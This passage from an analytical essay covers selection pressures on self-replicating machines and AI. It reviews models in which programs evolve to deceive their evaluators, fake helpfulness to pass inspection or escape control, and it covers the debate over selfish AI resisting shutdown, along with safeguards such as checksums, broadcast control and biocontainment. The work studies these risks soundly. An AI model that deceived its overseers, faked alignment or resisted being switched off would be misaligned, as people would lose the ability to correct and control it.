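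Locking preserves whatever earns resources, which may not be what people want. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts that vary independently, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who judge them. The total is greatest only when both parts are, so under locking, if fitness has an upper limit, the population evolves towards the greatest possible ability and the greatest possible deception.

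For example, suppose ability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 4. An honest program with the greatest ability gets 10, while an equally able program that is also as deceptive as possible gets 14. If both make locked copies, the deceptive type leaves 1.4 copies for each one the honest type leaves. If the deceptive type started as one in a million, it would be as common as the honest type after about 41 generations. The evaluators try to choose the most useful program each time, but they also select for the ability to mislead them.

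Harris suggests allocating resources by objective measures instead of human judgment. This could remove the advantage of deceiving evaluators, but selection could still lead to specification gaming. For example, if people reward factories by the weight of the solar cells they make, selection could favour factories that make heavy but useless cells.

The result about deception depends on strong assumptions. If deceiving people took resources away from useful work, or if evaluators penalised it when they found it, the best total might include little or no deception. Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The programs in it don't communicate, form coalitions or combine their code, and they can't change how they design successors in response to people or to one another. The main theorems describe where a population ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. If a single badly misaligned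 program could cause a catastrophe, it wouldn't be enough for nearly all the others to be safe.

The assumption that people allocate the resources is reasonable for programs in a data centre that people control. It is less reasonable for a factory that mines its own ore and collects sunlight, because the number of copies it can build depends mainly on what it finds.

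## Whether people can remain the ones who select

Under *selection by people*, the machines that multiply are the ones people want more of, as in Harris's model. Under *selection by survival*, they are whichever ones manage to copy themselves, as with factories that mine their own ore. The Price equation covers both, since it applies regardless of what determines how many copies a machine leaves.

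### What breeding has done to animal instincts

Domestic animals are replicators whose instincts people have changed by selection. The best-known experiment began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who took over after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The founders were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month to six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team then graded the foxes. Those in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle tolerated handling, and those in the highest wagged their tails and whined for attention.

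The team selected foxes for breeding only by tameness, typically choosing no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that any change would be inherited. By the sixth generation, some pups were licking the experimenters like dogs, and the team added a new top tameness class for them. Pups in this class made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s. Some foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, which nobody had selected for.

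In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the experiment's founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes there were already friendly, and some had white patches. Because the experiment didn't start with wild animals, it is weaker evidence than people had thought that tameness brings the other traits. But a strict breeding rule still made the foxes much tamer, which was the main result.

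Breeders can also change part of an instinct. A hunting wolf stalks, chases, bites and kills its prey. A border collie stalks and chases sheep but seldom bites them, because breeders have kept the start of the sequence and weakened the end. The result resembles a programmed instinct with a new condition for switching it off.

But selection by people doesn't have to produce gentle animals. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they point out that breeders have made some dogs vicious on purpose. By this definition, an army that bred ever deadlier machines would be domesticating them.

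Animals go feral when they regain control of their own reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Feral animals often become wary of people, sometimes without any genetic change. A kitten that meets no people in its first couple of months will usually grow up afraid of them, even if its mother was a pet. Dingoes, whose dog ancestors reached Australia more than 3,000 years ago, hunt for themselves and mostly avoid people. But most of the world's dogs also breed without human control, and many of them live around villages, where they eat scraps and tolerate people. So a population doesn't always become hostile when people lose control of its breeding, and it can stay tame if the animals still gain something from tameness.

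### The dispute over AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that people will keep control over which AI systems are selected. He argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between countries keeps people from selecting against that behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

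Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks argues that heredity doesn't require copying, because developers who train a new system from scratch still reuse designs and data that worked before.

The main disagreement is about whether such a process produces selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions, but a dog that attacks people is likely to be killed or kept from breeding. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A process is less Darwinian when designers choose changes they expect to work, and even less so when they also choose which results to keep. AI developers do both, and they also borrow from competitors and replace whole designs at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes within separate lines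 of descent.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then relying on a narrower one, blind selection, to show that the results will be selfish. This is a good objection, because his examples of selfishness include lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising cuckoo chicks, and both behaviors evolved without people selecting which animals bred.

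The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". Hendrycks applies it to any behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this, so an AI that takes over somebody's job can be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for an AI that wants to go on existing regardless of what its designers want. They note that one could also describe a cocker spaniel's genes as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders, but that this would add nothing to the explanation. A self-replicating machine that was selfish in either sense could compete with people, but only selfishness in the narrower sense would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

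Heylighen expects selection for usefulness to make AI systems submissive and prone to flattery, much as breeding has made many dogs eager to please. Hendrycks also expects flattery, because people reward an AI for saying what they believe is true, and so can reward it for telling them what they want to hear. A flattering machine may have no wish to dominate anyone, but it makes selection by people less reliable because they choose based on what it tells them.

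Hendrycks supports the third premise by arguing that competition often keeps people from choosing the safest machine. An AI so deeply involved in a company's work that switching it off would be expensive is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told not to break it, so a company that insists on the stricter rule may lose business. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, because he thinks people who have to choose whatever is most competitive are carrying out natural selection themselves.

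Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power have become safer despite economic competition. Passengers prefer safe airlines, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and its workings are hard to understand. But breeders changed plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety.

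The comparison with airlines works best when customers bear the risk, because passengers have an obvious reason to avoid an unsafe airline. Someone who buys solar cells from a lunar factory has less reason to care that the factory dug up a neighbouring base's ore, so regulators would have to apply the pressure that customers don't.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that hides its selfishness so that people will keep it. They object that such an AI must already be selfish, so this can't explain how it became selfish. But in Cicala and colleagues' experiment, programs evolved to behave differently under test, which suggests that deceptive behaviour doesn't need a selfish motive. The experiment gives little evidence of how likely such behaviour is in AI systems. Boudry and Friederich can also fairly ask why designers wouldn't notice selfishness building up over many generations and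 select against it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power or money, they would be feral, and selection could make them dangerously selfish. Somebody might set up such a contest deliberately or release the systems by mistake. Boudry still takes this possibility seriously in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would avoid the danger of blind selection, but people still wouldn't be the ones choosing.

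Their argument is therefore less reassuring about self-replicating machines than about chatbots. A company decides whether to release a chatbot's successor, but a factory that builds copies whenever it has enough material is feral from the day it lands, however carefully people designed it. To keep it domesticated, people would have to approve each copy or decide which factories receive something required for copying.

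### When helping people increases a machine's numbers

Village dogs suggest that replicators might stay friendly without human control over their breeding, provided they depend on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when this could happen. In their model, AI systems belong to lineages that share software and infrastructure. In each generation, a system either spends some of its resources on a service to people ("aligned" behaviour) or spends all of them on making more systems like itself ("self-directed" behaviour).

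For aligned behaviour to spread, people have to direct their support towards the AI systems that help them. If that help makes people richer and they then support every AI lineage equally, the self-directed lineages get the same benefit without having helped.

The model assumes that a failure sometimes hits a whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a flaw in its shared software. People then repair some of the systems. They repair each aligned system with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The average number of systems that each one leaves is:

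| Behaviour | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aligned | sh + a | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)h + a | m |

Here m is the normal number of successors, c is the fraction given up by helping, h is what human repair adds, and a is what the lineage can restore by itself.

Suppose m is 1.5, c is 10 per cent, h is 1, a is zero, and people target their help perfectly. A fully self-directed lineage grows by half in every normal generation but dies out at the first shared failure. In a fully aligned lineage, each system leaves 1.35 successors in a normal generation and one after a failure. If half the systems in a lineage are aligned, the averages are 1.425 and 0.5. After 20 generations that include one failure, the fully aligned lineage has grown about 300-fold and the mixed one about 418-fold. The mixed lineage loses half its members in the failure, but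 its faster growth in the other 19 generations more than makes up for the loss.

Aligned behaviour therefore works like insurance. Lo and Zhao show that the share of aligned systems that gives the fastest long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best share is 0 or 1. The first term is the value of the insurance compared with its cost. The second reflects the help that self-directed systems receive by mistake, and the third reflects the lineage's ability to repair itself.

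With a 5 per cent chance of failure and the other figures as before, the best share is one half. It falls to 38 per cent if people identify aligned systems correctly only 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 74 per cent. Even with perfect targeting, the best share is zero if the lineage can do just over half as much repair as people can.

People can get better results by also rewarding aligned systems in normal generations. If they judge alignment correctly 90 per cent of the time, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a system's normal output offsets the 10 per cent it loses by helping, and full alignment becomes the best strategy. Without such rewards, a mixture is best only if the systems in a lineage choose independently. If they all make the same choice in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none.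 Identical factories running the same program could easily all make the same choice.

A factory needs a drive to repair itself, but the better its self-repair works, the less it gains from human help. In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages can also invest in their own repair capacity. Once this protects them more than investing the same amount in helping people, the best strategy switches abruptly from helping to self-repair. A growing machine population can have a similar effect even if the technology doesn't change, because a fixed number of human repairers can do less for each machine. Making the machines depend entirely on human repair would limit the danger. In the model, AI systems that can't restore themselves can't drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse as people become too few to repair them.

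Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which people cut the number of copies made by any system they judge to be self-directed. Suppose they misjudge 10 per cent of systems. Helping people reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, convincingly faking help by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. If the penalty is only 10 per cent, self-directed systems do best. At 30 per cent, systems that really help do best. At 90 per cent, systems that fake help do best, because honest systems sometimes receive the heavy penalty by mistake. Only penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent favour real help, so people can't make up for poor inspections by raising the penalty.

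The effect of control may not last either. If a system that helps people makes 5 per cent fewer copies of itself each generation, and people stop rewarding or penalising systems, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its former value after 50 generations.

These results come from a model, and nobody has measured most of its quantities for real AI systems. Lo and Zhao left out normal rewards and self-repair and tried 400,000 combinations of plausible values. Selection favoured enough alignment for people to survive alongside a growing AI population in only 2.4 per cent of them. Lo and Zhao warn that this figure isn't a probability, because the ranges were illustrative. The model also treats alignment as a fixed behavioural tendency, but a more capable system might work out how people choose and change its behaviour to suit.

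### Whether control needs a central authority

Accurate inspection costs money, but everyone benefits if it keeps machines helpful. Lo and Zhao find that people who leave inspection to others can therefore do better than those who pay for it, until too few inspectors remain. Governments often handle such problems by taxing everyone, but that is harder when the people involved live under different governments.

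Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a future in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent beings but gradually eliminates everything people care about. Minds that spend time on humour, art or friendship might lose out to minds that only work and copy themselves. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits helped a mind to multiply. For example, it could support minds with lives worth living and tax those that did nothing but expand.

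Such a policy might need what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government or a sufficiently powerful machine could be one.

The case for including everyone is strong for self-replicating machines. Suppose 99 operators each limit themselves to 1,000 factories, while one more starts with a single factory and lets the number double every year. After 17 years, that operator has 131,072 factories, more than all the others combined. The other 99 have kept their own machines domesticated but no longer control most of the machines.

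One objection is that a singleton could be worse than the problem it solves. Bostrom acknowledges in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. If it selected machines for the wrong traits, there might be no independent power left to correct it. With competing authorities, people can at least compare results and abandon a policy that fails.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection will become more important, though they don't discuss Bostrom's proposal. People already control the reproduction of livestock and crops, and increasingly plan their own, so more intelligence should bring more of evolution under deliberate control. But many separate groups can each have deliberate control without coordinating. Each operator could choose its machines carefully and still choose the ones that expand fastest, for fear that the others will overtake it.

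Coordination might also work without a single authority. National regulators and international agreements have helped make flying safer without a world government. A similar arrangement for replicators would have to detect an unauthorised factory before it had made many copies. It would be easier to enforce if every factory needed a part that only a few suppliers could make, because those suppliers could refuse to serve anyone who broke the rules.

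## Machines designed so that their copies cannot evolve

Selection by people takes constant inspection and, where operators compete, a good deal of cooperation between them. A designer could avoid much of this work by making every copy identical, because selection cannot change a population that has no heritable differences.

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it is designed so that it can't survive a mutation or evolve, and so that it doesn't compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. They want national and international law to prohibit any other kind. They believe a diamond-building molecular assembler could meet the second condition by taking its carbon from acetylene or butane instead of the complex molecules most organisms live on. But people use acetylene and butane too, so a machine could be inherently safe in this sense and still compete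 with human interests.

### Catching errors in the instructions

Most of the design effort goes into the first condition. Freitas and Merkle would have each machine copy one fixed design exactly and leave out features that help living things evolve, such as sex, the exchange of instructions between different kinds of replicator, and descriptions that can grow longer over the generations.

No copying process is perfect, so the machine also has to check each copy. It can do this with a checksum, a short number calculated from a longer text. Changing even one letter of the text will almost certainly change the checksum. A replicator can calculate the checksum of each new description and compare it with the correct value. If the two differ, it halts construction, marks the copy for disposal or destroys it.

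Suppose a population makes 10¹² copies, and one copying in a million corrupts the description. This produces a million faulty descriptions. A 64-bit checksum has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so a random fault has a chance of about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ of giving the right value by luck. The expected number of faults that get through is

10⁶ × 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

The population would have to make its 10¹² copies about 18 trillion times before anyone should expect a single miss.

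This calculation assumes that the faults are random and that the check works. If the checking equipment fails once in a million checks, independently of the copying, about one of the million faulty descriptions will get through. The reliability of the equipment therefore matters far more than the length of the checksum. A second, independent checker with the same failure rate would reduce the expected number to one millionth.

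An error in the part of the description that specifies the checker is worse. If it goes undetected, the machine's descendants may stop checking and start to accumulate other errors. Something similar happens in cancer, which *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes as selection among variant cells, especially those that have lost the ability to repair DNA. It would be safer for a parent to check each copy before switching it on than to let the copy check itself. The parent should also pass on the original checksum, because if it calculates a new one from a damaged description, the damage will pass every later check.

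Encryption can make errors fatal without a separate comparison. The machine stores its description encrypted and decrypts it before building. With a suitable cipher, changing one bit of the stored text changes about half the bits of the decrypted text, so the constructor receives nonsense instead of plans for a slightly different factory.

Many common ciphers encrypt a text in small blocks, and an error in one block leaves most of the others readable. If the damaged block contained the rule about stopping on command, the factory might lose that rule but still be able to reproduce. The designer would need a cipher in which every part of the decoded description depends on the whole stored text.

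Destroying faulty copies is practical only if they are rare. The description of NASA's lunar factory takes up 272 billion bits. If one bit in a billion were copied wrongly, every copy would contain about 272 errors and would have to be destroyed. The machine therefore has to correct most errors before it checks for the remaining ones.

A simple method is to store the description three times and take a majority vote on each bit. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three versions have an error in the same place. If errors are independent, the chance of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per bit, or 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the whole description. Over the 1,048,575 copyings in twenty years of doubling, the expected total is a little less than one wrong bit. With five versions, the expected total falls to about three billionths of a bit. But a burst of radiation that damaged several versions at once would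 make the vote less reliable.

Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), recommends more efficient error-correcting codes, like those the Voyager spacecraft used to send data to Earth. These codes add bits, calculated from the message, that let the receiver find and repair errors. Ellery would give extra protection to the most critical instructions, such as the permitted number of offspring. He thinks machines can copy more accurately than living things because a cell must spend energy physically repairing its DNA, while a computer only has to flip a bit.

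Designers can also make their machines brittle, so that a small change to the design usually stops the machine from working. Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argues that living things evolve easily because they are the result of many small changes that worked. Engineers make larger jumps between designs and often rely on precise patterns that break easily. This is a reason not to use simulated evolution to design a replicator, because the result would probably tolerate changes that the designer wants to be fatal.

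Yudkowsky also asks whether anyone has audited the design to confirm that no probable mutation leads to another working machine. For the lunar factory, auditors would have to consider 272 billion single-bit changes and about 4 × 10²² two-bit changes. Nobody could test all of these one at a time, so the auditors would need general arguments about which changes could matter. Cicala and colleagues' experiment also showed that selection can favour replicators that tolerate errors. Brittleness is therefore a useful backup, but it doesn't replace accurate copying.

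### Machines that can't copy themselves alone

All these methods leave a complete set of building instructions inside each machine. Broadcast control instead keeps the instructions in a central computer, which transmits them one step at a time. Freitas and Merkle quote a description of the receiving machines as "gutless wonders" that can barely follow an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Such a machine can help build another like itself only while it is receiving commands. The operators can make something else by changing the commands.

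NASA's team noticed in 1980 that people on Earth could direct the lunar factory in this way. Konrad Zuse had suggested something similar in 1967. According to *More Recent Developments*, he acknowledged that people might question whether such a machine was really self-replicating, but suspected it would be the most practical design.

Broadcast control removes the usual way errors are inherited, because the machines store no description that could be corrupted. An error in the transmitted instructions reaches every machine at once, but the operators can correct it at the source before the next round of building.

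Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a cell, in which chemical messages from DNA in the nucleus direct as many as ten million ribosomes to build proteins. Viruses reproduce by supplying their own messages, which the ribosomes translate just as they do the cell's. Somebody with a transmitter could similarly take over a field of constructors, unless the constructors accepted only commands with proof of their origin. Distance also limits the arrangement, because a radio signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second but takes over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

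Vitamin dependence limits the machine's materials instead of its information. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes two such limits for a lunar replicator. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so people would send salt from Earth. Without it, the machines couldn't make certain magnets, transparent glass, or silicone plastics and oils. The machines would also depend on a depot near the lunar south pole for tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material. People could stop replication by cutting off either supply.

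Ellery and Eiben point out that the salt limit wouldn't work on Mars, and that central depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied. A factory might also get around a shortage by using less salt or taking it from broken machines. But a random error is more likely to delete a rule about stopping than to create a new way to extract sodium from lunar rock, so vitamin dependence protects better against mutation than a stopping rule does.

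### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, turned many of these ideas into the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*. It drafted the guidelines after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and published them for open review in 2000. Merkle attended the workshop, and Freitas later reviewed the draft.

According to the Guidelines, replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and the information they copy should be free of errors. Developers should encrypt any complete set of building instructions so that an error randomises it. They should also build in safeguards such as dependence on broadcasts or artificial vitamins, control signals routed so that parts of a machine can't work independently, and fixed termination dates. Replicators should leave a record that lets people trace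 them.

The first published version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines only "discouraged" evolution within a manufacturing system and mutation outside sealed laboratories. By version 4, presented in 2004, the guidelines required any self-replicating machine to be incapable of evolutionary change. They also advised manufacturers not to use such machines at all, citing work by Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix. Drexler and Phoenix argued that specialised tools arranged in a factory could make the same products more simply and efficiently, and that a tool removed from the factory would be as harmless as an unplugged light bulb.

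This advice is sensible where a conventional factory would do. It is less convincing for the Moon, where the main purpose of replication is to avoid launching the equipment from Earth.

The Guidelines are voluntary and were modelled on the US rules for recombinant DNA research, which many privately funded laboratories followed without being required to. In version 4, companies and regulators score their own compliance from 0 to 5 on each item. In a later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) acknowledges that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, so people would also need ways to detect and deactivate hostile replicators. Even if 99.99 per cent of developers obeyed a ban, the rest could still build them.

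Governments have shown less interest. As Freitas and Merkle report, the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill in 2003 that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines. In the final law, this became a study of "molecular self-assembly", a much narrower subject.

### Faults outside the instructions

Checksums and encryption protect the description, but a machine can also inherit a fault from the equipment that built it. Phoenix and Yudkowsky both raised this objection. The short gauge that led to more short gauges in the lunar factory was an example of such a fault.

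Whether such faults die out or build up depends on how much of a parent's error passes to its copies. A simple model is

eₙ₊₁ = e₀ + k × eₙ

Here eₙ is the error in the machinery of generation n, e₀ is the new error that each round of building adds, and k is the fraction of the parent's error that the copy inherits. Suppose e₀ is 1 per cent and the first machine is perfect. If k is 0.5, the error never rises above 2 per cent. If k is 1, it grows by one percentage point each generation. If k is 1.5, because a bad tool makes a worse one, the error passes 100 per cent in the tenth generation.

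A designer can keep k small by supplying accurate gauges from outside, so that no machine has to measure its copies against its own worn parts. The designer can also use parts that fit together in only a few positions. Freitas and Merkle give Lego bricks and individual atoms as examples, in contrast to metal that a machine cuts to size. A slightly bent arm can still push a brick firmly into place, and the finished object will be as straight as if a perfect arm had built it.

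Most inherited faults would only make the machines work badly. The dangerous ones would help a machine to copy itself or make it harder to control. For example, a misaligned assembly arm might damage the radio receiver in each factory it builds and also misalign the new factory's arm, which would pass the fault on. These factories would not receive orders to stop, so they might make more copies than factories with working receivers. Checking their instructions would not reveal the fault, so inspectors would have to check the receivers too.

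### Learning, redesign and the cost of staying the same

Even machines with identical instructions and flawless bodies can come to behave differently if they learn. Freitas and Merkle warn that a replicator becomes less safe as it gathers information from more varied sources, and as it passes more of its memory to its offspring. Ellery and Eiben would stop machines from learning during use by fixing the connection strengths in their neural networks beforehand, and would remove their ability to send messages to other replicators.

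They admit that this creates a dilemma. Their machine would print its own analogue circuits, which would vary slightly between copies. Each circuit would need small adjustments to work properly, and the ability to make them is a form of learning.

One compromise would be to let a machine learn but build its copies from the original description, so that they inherited nothing it had learned. If a factory picked up a bad habit, its copies would not inherit it. But every new factory would have to learn about its site from the beginning, even if its parent had spent years on similar ground next door.

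Deliberate redesign is harder to prevent. *More Recent Developments* describes a 1991 paper by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, who expected artificial organisms to modify their own instructions and pass the improvements on. Error correction would not stop a machine from changing its description on purpose, because the machine can calculate a matching checksum for the new version. People could instead require a digital signature that only they can produce, but a machine that can rebuild itself might remove the part that checks the signature, just as it might remove an off switch.

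Forbidding change also makes the machines less useful. A design that can't adapt may fail in conditions its designers didn't foresee, and if every factory is identical, a single flaw could stop them all. Exact copying preserves the designer's mistakes, so every copy would inherit a badly chosen drive. Freitas and Merkle themselves think evolvable hardware would probably improve faster than centrally planned machines, so they expect people to be tempted by it.

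Ellery and Eiben describe a way to keep some of the benefits of evolution. In their proposed system, EvoSphere, the plans for robots can combine and vary freely, but only one central plant can build the robots. New robots go through a training period, and only those that do their job well can contribute to the next generation. People can end the process by closing the plant, although robots already built would continue to operate. This design allows evolution and returns to selection by people, which the single plant helps them enforce.

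### The dispute over interstellar probes

The longest argument about whether replicators can stay the same is about self-replicating space probes, which nobody has built. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any civilisation interested in exploring the galaxy would eventually send out probes that travel to other stars and build more probes from the material there. They would reach every part of the galaxy within millions of years, a short time compared with its age. We have found none in our solar system, so Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists.

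The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation wouldn't build the probes. As the blog Centauri Dreams summarises their case, the probes would behave too much like viruses, spreading unchecked and endangering their makers and anyone else they met. *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, a forum post about a later paper on the debate, says they feared that a mutation might give a probe a motive to destroy its makers' home world, or let it escape the limit on its reproduction and consume everything it could reach.

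Ellery objects that Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if every civilisation is equally cautious, since a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes. He also argues that the probes need not evolve, because error-correcting codes can make mutations as rare as the designer likes. He calculates that probes could spread through the galaxy in 23 generations, so no line of descent would include more than 23 rounds of copying.

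With the three-version vote described earlier, a description as long as the lunar factory's would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of acquiring a wrong bit along any particular line of descent. But Sagan and Newman's argument requires only one bad line. If each probe built two others, 23 generations would involve about 17 million copyings, and about 14 of them would introduce an uncorrected error. Using five versions would reduce that expected number from 14 to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. So Ellery's conclusion about copying errors holds if the designer sets the standard for the whole population rather than for a single line.

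Interstellar probes would have to rely mostly on error correction to keep their copies from evolving. As Ellery notes, people can't control a distant probe by cutting off central supplies. Broadcast control would also be impractical for step-by-step construction. Tipler did want people to send the probes new designs by radio, though, so that they would never become obsolete. But a probe that accepts new designs can change without any copying error, and its security would depend on who could send them.

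Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues for a third outcome, in which the probes break down rather than stay the same or evolve into something dangerous. Machinery with limited accuracy builds less accurate machinery, and the errors would eventually grow out of control, as in the model above when k is large. Each civilisation might then have only a small sphere of working probes around it, and we would have to be very lucky to live inside one.

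Kowald and Ellery largely address different problems. Ellery's codes protect stored information, while the errors Kowald describes can build up in the equipment that reads it and builds the next machine. The outcome therefore depends on whether a designer can keep k well below 1 for physical parts. Kowald argues that the optimal design always leads to a breakdown, but a designer who valued reliability over fast expansion or saving resources might choose a different one. The absence of probes doesn't settle the matter. Tipler explains it by the absence of extraterrestrial intelligence, but Sagan and Newman's explanation and Kowald's fit it equally well.

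*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument relies on digital error correction. Suppose a machine stays in one place, its goals take up a million bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of decaying each year. If the machine stores three copies of its goals and repairs them every year, the chance of even one permanent error in a billion years is about 0.3 per cent. With five copies, it is about one in 100 billion.

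The storage part of this argument is strong if the versions are kept far enough apart that one accident can't destroy them all. Preserving what the statement means in practice is harder. A factory told to leave enough ore for "the people nearby" may later have to decide whether that includes a colony of a kind its designers never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues would have AI systems that understand the original intentions settle such cases. Those systems would then have to stay faithful to the intentions, and error correction can help with this only if they had the right goals at the start. Perfect preservation would also prevent later generations from correcting a goal they had come to see as a mistake.

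### Evidence from engineered microbes

Nobody can yet test these safeguards on a self-replicating factory, but biologists have tested similar ones on bacteria and yeast. They measure the escape rate, the fraction of a contained population that survives or replicates despite its safeguard. The US National Institutes of Health use a limit of one cell in 10⁸.

A litre of dense bacterial culture can contain about 10¹² cells, so even a safeguard that only one cell in 10⁸ escapes would leave 10,000 survivors. Any of them might start a new population in which every cell was free of the safeguard.

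Some safeguards are kill switches, which make a cell produce a poison when it leaves its intended surroundings. *Rational Design of Evolutionarily Stable Microbial Kill Switches* (Stirling et al., 2017) describes one for the gut bacterium *E. coli* that acts when the temperature drops, as it would outside an animal's body. The switch still worked after 140 generations in the laboratory. After ten days in the guts of mice, the escape rate was less than one in 10⁵, but this doesn't show that the switch meets the US limit.

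Kill switches are hard to keep working because almost any mutation that disables the poison gene lets the cell survive, and such mutations are common. A switch that leaks a little poison also slows the cell's growth, so mutants without a working switch can take over the population before the switch is needed. A stopping rule in a self-replicating factory has the same weakness if factories that follow it make fewer copies.

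Other safeguards make the cell depend on a nutrient. Freitas and Merkle describe therapeutic gut bacteria that lack the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The gut supplies thymidine, but outside it the bacteria die within 72 hours. The safeguard can fail if a cell finds thymidine in decaying matter or picks up the missing gene from a wild bacterium.

Synthetic nutrients avoid the first of these problems. In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, Mandell and colleagues (2015) redesigned essential proteins in *E. coli* to work only with an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. A cell with one altered protein can escape if a mutation allows the protein to work with an ordinary amino acid. When they combined several alterations, they detected no escapes, with a detection limit of 2.2 × 10⁻¹², about 4,500 times lower than the US limit.

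Hirota and colleagues (2017), in *A Novel Biocontainment Strategy Makes Bacterial Growth and Survival Dependent on Phosphite*, made bacteria depend on a simpler chemical, phosphite, which is rare in nature. All cells need phosphorus, and most get it from phosphate. The researchers removed the bacteria's means of taking in phosphate and gave them genes for using phosphite. They tested about five trillion cells over 21 days and found none that could grow without phosphite (detection limit 1.94 × 10⁻¹³).

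These figures are upper limits on the escape rate under each experiment's conditions. An industrial tank of 100,000 litres could hold 10¹⁷ cells, and a rate just below Hirota and colleagues' detection limit would still allow nearly 20,000 escapes. The tests were also short compared with the time an organism might spend in the wild.

Kunjapur and colleagues (2021) ran a longer test in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution and in coculture with mammalian cells*. They grew three populations of bacteria that depended on a synthetic amino acid, and gradually reduced the supply over 100 days. None evolved the ability to live without it, but by the end they could grow normally on a tenth of the concentration their ancestors had needed. Organisms can therefore remain dependent on an ingredient while evolving to need less of it, so that people would have to withhold more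 of it to stop their growth. The operators of a lunar factory that relied on imported salt would have to watch for a similar drop in the amount it needed.

More recent work has extended these methods to other organisms and made further safeguards possible. In *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, Hoffmann and Cai (2024) made an essential yeast protein fall apart unless the hormone estradiol was present, which reduced the escape rate to below one in 10⁸. In *Engineering a genomically recoded organism with one stop codon*, Grome and colleagues (2025) freed two of the three-letter codons in the genetic code of *E. coli* so that each could specify a different synthetic amino acid. In principle, a designer could use this to make a cell depend on two artificial nutrients at once.

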